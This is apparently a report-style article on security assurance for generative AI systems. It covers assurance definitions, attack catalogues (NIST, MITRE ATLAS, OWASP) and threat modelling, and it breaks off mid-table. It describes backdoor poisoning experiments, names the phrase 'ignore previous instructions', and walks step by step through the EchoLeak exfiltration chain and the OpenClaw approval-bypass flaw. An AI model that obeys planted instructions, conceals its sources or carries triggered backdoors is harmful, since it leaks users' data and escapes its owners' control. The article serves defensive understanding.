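# Security assurance and evaluation frameworks for generative AI systems

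## What security assurance means for a generative AI system

Security assurance is the branch of computer security concerned with how much reason there is to believe that a system will withstand attack. Buyers, auditors and governments wanted this assurance from software makers long before generative AI existed. They now want it for systems that write text and code, read private documents and act on a user's behalf, but the older methods of providing it only partly work for these systems.

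Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system enforces its security policy against attackers. A security policy specifies who may do what with which information, for instance that only the owner of a mailbox may have its messages forwarded. The question of whether a chatbot is secure has no answer until someone has set such a policy.

*Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists six definitions of the term. An older one, from a glossary for US national security systems, treats assurance as a "measure of confidence" that a system's features, practices and architecture enforce the security policy. A later one, which NIST adapted from a 2019 international standard, requires "grounds for justified confidence" in a security claim. The later wording suits AI better because a team can be very confident without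 any grounds. The definition in NIST's *System Assurance* is stricter and also requires confidence that the system is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities", which nobody can honestly offer for a present-day language model.

The Google white paper *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) stays close to the older US wording in its working definition. It describes assurance as the work that several teams do to reach "high confidence" that Google's features, practices, procedures, controls and architecture enforce its security policies. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack.

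### Building, safety and compliance

Grzelak and colleagues compare assurance with quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the process that makes them. Builders design, install and run the controls, while assurance staff check whether the controls operate as intended and look for gaps. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, similarly distinguishes functionality, the strength of a control, from assurance, the confidence one may have in it. For example, a filter that strips hidden text from incoming mail may be excellent, but its owner has little assurance until someone has tried hard to get past it.

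Safety generally covers unintended harm, while security covers harm that someone intends. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this distinction with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise might corrupt the message, Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes it again when the message arrives. This catches accidental changes, but an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against her requires a number that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a thousand ordinary conversations with a generative AI system are decent evidence about accidental failures but poor evidence about whether an opponent could find a conversation that makes it fail.

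Safety and security overlap in practice. A car that drives safely may be open to remote hacking, and a hijacker can then make it crash. The terms are also used differently. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, while NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists bypassing a model's restrictions as an attacker's goal. Which department handles the problem matters little for assurance. If someone is trying to cause the failure, the evidence has to come from tests and arguments that assume an attacker.

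Compliance means meeting the requirements of a document, and conformity assessment checks whether a system meets them. Grzelak and colleagues treat compliance as a neighbouring field outside their scope, though they expect assurance work to help with policy requirements as well. A system can satisfy every clause of a standard and still fall to an attack that the drafters did not foresee. An audit can also fail a system that resists attack very well because paperwork is missing. Audits may still produce useful evidence, such as proof that access logs exist and that someone reads them.

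### How an assurance programme runs

Google's programme has four functions, which all feed into a fifth activity, remediation. Vulnerability management is the continuous search for known weaknesses in code, storage, and the systems that hold training data and run training. In detection and response, staff watch for signs that an attack has got past the controls, such as unusual traffic or access to sensitive data, and then contain the intruder. Threat intelligence is the study of attackers' motives and current techniques. Red teaming tests a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and at Google it also tests whether the detection staff notice the attack.

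Grzelak and colleagues give an example of how the functions connect. Threat intelligence analysts identify a group of attackers and pass its techniques to the red team, which builds new attack scenarios from them. Vulnerability management staff use the red team's findings to write automatic tests for the same weakness, and detection staff use them to learn what they would have missed. The system becomes safer only when remediation fixes the weakness.

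In the white paper, Google's staff describe their own company's practice, but they give no figures on how many weaknesses the loop finds or misses. The paper is useful as an overview of the work. The confidence it describes is that of insiders. A customer who never sees the red team's findings needs another basis for confidence, usually an assurance case (a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence) or an outside assessor's verdict.

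### The parts of the system and the basic attacks

A generative AI system is a good deal more than its model, and an attacker may start from any part of it:

- The model is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, determine how it behaves. Some file formats for weights can also carry program code that runs when a computer loads the file.
- The system prompt is the text of instructions that the application's developer places ahead of the user's input.
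- Retrieval is a search component that fetches documents and adds them to what the model reads. Engineers call the arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- Tools are functions that the model can call, such as sending a message or running code. A system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, is an agent.
- Memory is whatever the software stores from earlier sessions and feeds back to the model later.
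- Infrastructure is everything underneath: servers, chips, software libraries, access controls and logs. Ordinary computer security applies here in full.

A generative AI system can be insecure even if each part passes its own tests, because some weaknesses appear only when the layers interact. Grzelak and colleagues therefore insist on end-to-end testing.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads, such as an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. The potential harm is greater with an agent. In Google's example, instructions inside a message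 could lead a mail agent to use the user's authority to forward sensitive information or delete data.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. The user is the attacker here, not the victim as in the mail example.

Data poisoning means planting training or retrieval data so that a system later misbehaves. NIST describes an inexpensive way to poison a training set that is distributed as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there. In its glossary, NIST limits the term to training data and classifies tampering with documents that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection, so the same incident may be called data poisoning in one report and indirect prompt injection in another.

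### Why ordinary testing earns less confidence here

Conventional software testing rests on assumptions that programmers seldom state. It assumes that a program does the same thing each time it gets the same input, and that the code treats whole classes of inputs alike, so a few tests can stand for many. It also assumes that the program won't treat data as instructions, and that the program in use is the same one that was tested. Real software sometimes violates each of these assumptions, but engineers can usually find out where, which they mostly can't do with a language model.

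The same prompt may produce different responses at different times, so a few good results are weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary code, as Grzelak and colleagues warn. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 90% chance of never working in ten test runs.

Testers also cannot try every possible input. The same is true of most software, but a tester can read ordinary code and see that two inputs take the same path. No one can yet read a large model's weights that way, and a harmless-looking change of phrasing may alter the result. Grzelak and colleagues conclude that tests on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on another input that an attacker has crafted. David C makes the same point about filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

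The most fundamental problem is that a language model receives instructions and data as text in the same prompt, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. NIST likens this flaw, which makes prompt injection possible, to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can also be fixed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation. Developers can train it to give priority to some text, or mark other text as data, and these measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate prompt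 injection.

If that is right, assurance for these systems has to aim at ensuring that an attacker gains little from prompt injection, since it cannot aim at ruling injection out. An identifiable person also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the owner cannot tolerate that risk. The argument depends on how current models work, and a different architecture could weaken it, but it seems sound for a system that goes live this year.

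Assurance also has to cover the supply chain, since one organisation may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the application. If a company rents a model over the internet, the supplier may replace the version the company tested, so the old results no longer describe the system in use. The European standards body ETSI includes a principle on updates in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, organisations should treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess its security.

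Ordinary testing works as well as ever for the conventional code around the model. For example, a programmer can test a fixed rule that an agent may call only four named tools. Grzelak and colleagues would rather rely on such limits than on the model's good behaviour, as would David C.

### Who needs the assurance, and from whom

The model developer trains the model and knows most about its data and weights. The deployer builds the model into a product or uses it directly, chooses the prompt, documents and tools, and is usually accountable for the result. An assessor examines the evidence on someone else's behalf. A regulator sets legal duties and may enforce them. The affected user bears the harm if the assurance was wrong, and may never have used the system. For example, an honest applicant who loses an interview to the candidate with the hidden text has never seen the recruiter's software.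 ETSI includes such people by listing "affected entities" alongside end-users.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. ETSI's own technical roles are developer, system operator and data custodian, and AI News gives the example of a financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud and so becomes both developer and operator. Such a firm cannot rely on a supplier for evidence about the changes it made. If a deployer only rents a model, much of the evidence it needs is held by a company that may not want to share it.

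### Five kinds of "framework"

All these parties refer to frameworks, which are published documents that organise threats, risks, controls or requirements. The word covers too many kinds of document. ETSI's standard lists 25 background references, nine of them with "framework" in the title. The list mixes a European law, an international standard, government guidance and company white papers, including one on Google's Secure AI Framework. It helps to sort such documents by what a company can truthfully claim after using them.

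| Kind | What it contains | Example | What a user of it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogue | Known attacks, in some order | NIST's taxonomy of attacks | "We considered these attacks" |
| Risk-management process | Steps for finding, weighing and treating risks | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "We decide about risks methodically" |
| Control catalogue | Measures to choose from | NIST's SP 800-53 | "We have these measures in place" |
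| Certifiable standard | Requirements that an assessor can check | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security | "An assessor found that we meet these requirements" |
| Law | Duties with legal force | The EU's AI Act | "We meet our legal duties" |

None of the claims in the last column is that the system resists attack, though each can support that claim. A seller who responds to a question about prompt injection by offering a certificate has not answered the question.

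Some projects combine security controls with a taxonomy of attacks. For example, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to uses such as chat assistants and agents, and draws on NIST's attack taxonomy.

### "SI" and "AI" in US documents

"Super Intelligence" in that project's name has the same scope as "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not statutes. The order takes its definition of SI from the existing statutory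 definition of AI, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, found that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October but left earlier publications unchanged. Its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", and Giella found both "AI" and "SI" on other departments' websites. Anyone searching for US guidance should try both terms. Federal documents do not use "SI" to mean what technology companies mostly mean by "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability; an "SI agent" in a NIST draft is an ordinary AI agent.

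## The threats and the catalogues that list them

An attacker can target a generative AI system at any stage, from the collection of its training data to its daily use. Attacks vary widely in what they require. An attacker must break in to steal a model's weights, but can jailbreak the model with just an account and some patience. Attackers also combine different attacks, and a successful attack on a real product usually takes several steps.

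### Attacks on training data, model files and weights

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who poisons that text usually wants to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker must get documents into the training set and later get the trigger into the model's input. The owner loses control over what the model does when the trigger appears, and may have to retrain the model to regain it.

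Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of planted text, so large models looked fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

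The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much clean data. They ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

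The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the team chose it because they could measure it without any further training. Their evidence on more dangerous behaviour comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly under further training on clean data. The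 experiments do not show whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives everything a developer does afterwards, or whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a huge training set makes poisoned examples ineffective. One person could write 250 web pages, though getting them past a developer's data filters may be harder.

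Most companies download models rather than train them, along with software libraries and extensions. An attacker can publish a tampered version under a plausible name or take over the account of someone who maintains a popular one. If the tampered file contains program code, the attacker gains control of the computer that loads it. If only the weights have changed, a malware scanner won't detect the tampering, because the harm is in the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that the original developer could plant a backdoor in the weights, but so could anyone who fine-tuned the model, merged it with another, compressed it or hosted the download. The paper adds that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything out, whatever its weights encode.

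The weights are also worth stealing. They are files, so an intruder or dishonest employee who copies them has the model. A customer with an account and enough money for the queries can make a rougher copy without breaking in, by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The developer loses the value of the training and control over how the model is used, since a thief can run stolen weights without the usual filters, train the refusals away, and look for jailbreaks in private.

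Models memorise some of the text they train on, particularly passages that occur many times. In training-data extraction, an attacker prompts the model with the start of such a passage and collects what follows. A related attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Both need little more than query access, though it helps to know part of the text already. These attacks breach confidentiality, which can be serious for a company that has fine-tuned a model on customer records, because the access controls on the original database do not protect records that the model can reproduce.

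### Attacks on the running system

A jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts. The attacker may wrap a forbidden request in a story, put it in code, spread it over many turns or use a program to search for wordings that work. A successful jailbreak bypasses the developer's rules, and the harm often falls on somebody outside the conversation.

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application's instructions, for example by getting a shop's assistant to reveal its system prompt or promise a refund. People disagree about where to draw the line between this and a jailbreak. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways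 the application's developer did not intend. Under this definition, an honest user can cause a prompt injection by accident.

Indirect injection is worse for the owner because the attacker doesn't need an account. The attacker only has to place text where the model will read it, such as in a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and can then see and do whatever the user's session can. The success rate against current models depends heavily on the defence and on how hard the attacker tries.

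Planted text can also have lasting effects. A poisoned document in a company's search index affects everyone whose question retrieves it, provided the attacker has worded it to rank highly in searches. The document can do harm without containing any instructions, for example by giving a false bank account number for a supplier. If an agent has memory, an attacker can get it to save a note that the software feeds back in later sessions. Matsuoka warns that deleting the email that carried the attack does not remove the note. Replacing the model does not remove it either.

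Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its authority tricks it into misusing that authority. An agent fits this description well because it holds the user's credentials, so an attacker who steers it doesn't need to steal them. OWASP calls the underlying weakness "excessive agency" and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. For example, an agent meant only to read one person's calendar might have a tool that also deletes entries, access to the whole company's calendars, and no requirement to ask before deleting.

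Every answer uses computing time, so an attacker can overload a service by sending very long inputs, provoking very long outputs or making an agent loop. Other users lose access if the service has a fixed capacity, but if capacity grows with demand, the service stays up and the owner pays for the extra computing. The attacker needs an account, a stolen key or an application open to the public. OWASP lists these attacks under "unbounded consumption", along with copying a model through mass queries, because a missing limit on use makes both possible.

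### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail and their company's files. In January 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak such material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, take the attack apart step by step:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text. The attackers worded the email as a business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
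2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval component put the email into the prompt beside internal documents. The email's instructions had Copilot write confidential data into a web address in its answer. Copilot removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them, with the address at the foot of the text.
3. A link still needs a click. The attackers therefore had Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's software would try to load automatically.
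4. A browser policy blocked images from unknown domains. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list of permitted ones, however, and it would fetch any address on request, so it carried the data out.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, which left the employee with no hint of where the answer had come from.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711 (its number in the public list of software flaws). EchoLeak showed that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on a customer.

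Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair only if "its kind" means exploits that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in the same product. In that attack too, an email carried the injection and Copilot fetched sensitive data from the inbox. Copilot then hid the data as invisible characters in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had found another way to extract data.

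EchoLeak also shows why counting layers of defence can mislead. An attacker can work on one filter at a time until it fails and then start on the next, so three filters that each stop 90% of attacks may let through more than the one in a thousand expected if they were independent. The filters also left a stranger's email and the company's secrets in the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two, but admit that Copilot would then ignore some information the employee wants.

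### OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and manage through a control page in the browser. Early in 2026, security researchers showed that a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take over the computer if its owner opened a malicious web page.

The control page let a web link specify which server it should connect to. It connected without asking the owner and sent that server the access token, the secret that proves a user may give the agent commands. The agent accepted connections only from the owner's machine, so the attacker could not use the token directly. But the agent's server did not check which website had opened a connection, so a script on the attacker's page could connect through the owner's browser. The token also gave permission to change the agent's settings. The attacker could turn off the prompts that ask the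 owner to approve commands, move the commands out of the container meant to confine them, and then run any command.

The flaw came from ordinary web security mistakes, and an attacker did not have to fool the model to exploit it. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29. The agent made the loss larger because it was designed to run commands and often held credentials for its owner's other accounts. The approval prompts and the container might have limited the damage from a prompt injection, but an attacker with the token could turn them off.

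MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, investigated OpenClaw for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. According to a profile page, *MITRE Corporation*, the investigation dates from 9 February 2026 and yielded seven new techniques.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's catalogue is a taxonomy meant to give researchers and standards writers a common vocabulary. The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), or AI 100-2 E2025. It treats predictive AI, such as spam filters, separately from generative AI. It lists evasion (inputs that cause a wrong output), poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and adds misuse, which includes jailbreaks, for generative systems.

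Within each part, NIST classifies attacks by the life-cycle stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A reader who looks up a poisoning attack, for example, can see that the attacker must control some training data. The 2025 edition also added an index of attacks and mitigations, so a test report can cite a specific entry instead of a vague term like "adversarial attack".

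NIST published the draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft keeps the same hierarchy. According to the NIST bulletin announcing it, the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and lists them in a separate index. Because the text may still change, a contract or test plan should cite the 2025 edition for now and note which agent attacks it takes from the draft.

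### How MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks

ATLAS is a matrix modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. Each column is a tactic, or attacker's goal, such as gaining initial access or extracting data. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. MITRE also provides mitigations, along with case studies that map real or demonstrated attacks to these tactics and techniques.

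The catalogue has grown so fast that a count is of little use without its date. The figures below come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) and LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, with the latest from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals.

| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
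| 5.4.0, February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | – | 35 | 57 |

The increase to 170 is smaller than it looks, because techniques and sub-techniques together already totalled 140 in February, and EC-Council gives no separate figure for sub-techniques.

Much of the growth in ATLAS concerns agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with 16 companies produced or helped to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. Reviews of the catalogue also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) marked ATLAS as having no coverage of multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had begun adding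 techniques for agents that September.

Since autumn 2025 MITRE has also labelled each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it. These labels are probably the most useful feature of ATLAS for deciding what to defend against first, but each label covers only one technique. Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for separate techniques as evidence for an attack that combines them. He studied a scenario in which many agents carry a dormant instruction and a later message triggers them all to destroy data. Researchers or attackers have shown most of the steps separately, but he found no case of the full sequence in public evidence up to 5 August 2026.

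### How OWASP ranks risks

OWASP writes for developers and keeps its lists to ten entries. It published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August (LLM stands for large language model). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
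6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the index that a retrieval component searches
10. Improper output handling

The entries differ in type. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation is an outcome that can occur without an attacker. Excessive agency rose from sixth place and unbounded consumption from tenth.

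For its 2026 LLM Top 10, OWASP checked its experts' ranking against recorded incidents for the first time. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them with enough detail. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. OWASP kept it first, arguing that few clean cases reach a public database because teams "fight injection hard". That may be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because there would be few records whether prompt injection was rare or well defended against. Another possible reason for the low count is that people classify incidents by what was lost, so an injection attack such as EchoLeak could easily be recorded as a data leak. Either way, prompt injection's first place rests on expert judgement. For excessive agency, the experts and the incident record agree, according to Michael Bargury of the security company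 Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026).

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries include agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), a blog post from the security vendor A10 Networks, assigns the LLM list to the model layer and the agentic list to the execution layer. This division is helpful but imprecise, because excessive agency, an execution risk, is now third on the LLM list. A team that builds an agent needs both lists. For teams that must also meet other frameworks, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities from four of its lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

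### EchoLeak in each catalogue

The table shows how the catalogues differ by classifying a single attack, EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to the 2023 OWASP list, and the OWASP row gives the nearest 2026 headings.

| Catalogue | Where EchoLeak goes | What the entry captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection on a deployed generative system, with loss of privacy | The attacker's goal, and the need to control only something the model reads | The link filter, the image and the Teams service |
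| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence that includes indirect prompt injection and then exfiltration through the way the software displays an answer | The order of events, and so the places where a defender could break the chain | Which fault the developer should mend first |
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt injection, excessive agency, improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure | The weaknesses in the application, with advice on each | The order of events |
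| OWASP agentic list | Agent goal hijacking | The outsider's takeover of the assistant's task | The route by which the data left |

ATLAS would be most useful to a tester planning an attack, and OWASP to a developer deciding what to fix. The NIST entry is best for making sure that two reports use "prompt injection" in the same sense. The table also shows the danger of reading only the top of a ranked list, since improper output handling, the fault that let the data out of Copilot, ranks tenth in 2026.

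### Can an owner configure these risks away?

*Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026), published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*, maps attacks from OWASP and ATLAS onto the layers of a generative AI system. It concludes that many of the risks are "structural rather than configurable", which limits what perimeter defences and written policies can achieve. If that is right, no choice of settings will make such a system safe, and many of the risks will remain even after its owner has followed every hardening guide.

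The claim holds up well for prompt injection, since no setting can separate instructions from data inside the prompt. Citadelo reports that the 2026 OWASP list treats injection as something developers cannot prevent and must design around. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Such a proof may rule out a permanent defence, but it does not show how likely a particular attacker is to breach a particular system. Copilot received two fixes in under a year for two versions of the same leak, which is more modest evidence but perhaps more persuasive.

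Poisoning and memorisation are structural in a weaker sense. Both come from the way models learn, and a company that rents a model can do nothing about either. The model's developer can reduce both risks by checking where data comes from, removing duplicates and keeping personal records out, although the finding about 250 documents means the checks would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents.

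Ordinary engineering can address several other risks on the lists. A team can choose a file format for weights that cannot carry code, a quota can limit how much an attacker spends, and an owner can remove a tool that the agent doesn't need. OpenClaw's developers repaired their control page. By a rough count, owners or developers could largely remove more than half of the risks in OWASP's ten entries.

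The claim is also about causes, while an owner mainly cares about losses. The injection in EchoLeak was structural, but the leak also needed software that loaded external images and a permitted service that would fetch any address. Microsoft could change both. Matsuoka argues more generally that a malicious instruction may do nothing in a system without the authority to act on it, and that even a sound model can do a lot of damage if it has too many permissions.

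A system's owner can prevent much of the harm by restricting its permissions, but this makes the system less useful. A Copilot that never read mail from outside the company would have been immune to the EchoLeak email, but it also could not have told an employee what a customer had written.

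## Writing a threat model for one system

The attack catalogues cover AI systems in general. The owner of a particular product needs a threat model to work out which attacks matter for it. A threat model describes what the owner is protecting, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. To write one, the team draws the data flows, marks where untrusted text enters, lists assets and permissions, names the attackers and their resources, lists possible attacks, ranks them, and decides which to treat and which to accept.

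The worked example that follows is invented. A company runs a mail assistant on a commercial model hosted by a supplier. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches customer records, drafts replies and can send mail. It handles 200,000 messages a day, and the company assumes that 20 of them contain an attack.

### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows outside people and systems, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew one for a small company's real system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows. Only 3 of the processes used a language model.

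In the mail assistant, an email goes from the sender to the company's mail server and then to a program that assembles the prompt. The program sends the prompt to the supplier's model, which may request a record search or a new message. Search results go back into the prompt. Prompt assembly combines the company's instructions and a stranger's email into one text, and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats it as a major security boundary. It is easy to leave off the diagram because it looks like routine data handling.

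The team then marks trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts with different privileges. A healthcare case study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), defined eight trust zones, treated every flow between them as a possible attack path, and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. That assumption would be risky here because customer records sit inside the company's own zone, but some fields contain text that customers typed. Marking text by who wrote it is safer than marking it by where it is stored. Untrusted text then has two entry points to the mail assistant, through incoming mail and through the free-text fields in customer records.

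### Assets, permissions and limits

The assistant's main assets are the customer records, the contents of the emails, the company's reputation as a sender, and the API key for the supplier's model. It can read all incoming email, search every customer record, and send email to any address without anyone's approval. The team should record the permissions the software actually has, which are often broader than the task needs.

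Microsoft also recommends deciding early what the system must never do. For the mail assistant, the company writes a policy that the team can test against: "The assistant may send a customer's record to that customer and to nobody else outside the company."

### Attackers and their resources

A claim that a system is secure against hackers means little unless it specifies which hackers. In a report on protecting model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the tiers.

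| Tier | Comparable to | Budget for one operation, up to | Level that should stop most such attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an employee with access | $1 million | SL3 |
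| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level has a list of security measures. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricts how staff can interact with the weights. SL5 requires weights to stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

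The levels cover only the theft of weights, and RAND excluded prompt injection unless it leads to running code. A supplier that meets SL3 therefore gives the mail company some assurance that its model is hard to steal, but none about how the model handles a hostile email. The OC tiers are easier to reuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied them to the know-how behind AI models, and their experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly use some routes, including exposed credentials and misconfigured systems.

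An attacker's resources matter less if the attacker already has good access to the system. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) classifies attackers by whether their access comes through the supply chain, through the model's public interface, or from being an insider. The mail assistant's team should record both resources and access, because anyone with an email account can send text that its model will read.

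An OC1 attacker would probably paste in an injection text found online. An OC2 attacker could spend weeks rewording an email and studying the replies, so a filter that stops known wordings would no longer be enough. OC3 includes an employee who edits customer records and a gang that steals the supplier key. An OC4 attacker might break into the supplier and read the prompts there, which no change to the assistant's own software would prevent. The company plans for OC3 because criminals can sell customer records.

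### Listing attacks with STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The team goes through the diagram and asks whether each type of threat could occur at each part. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* pairs each type with the security property it violates. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reinterprets all six for AI systems.

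| STRIDE threat | Property violated | STRIDE-AI version | Example in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A fake model service collects users' prompts | A stranger poses as a customer |
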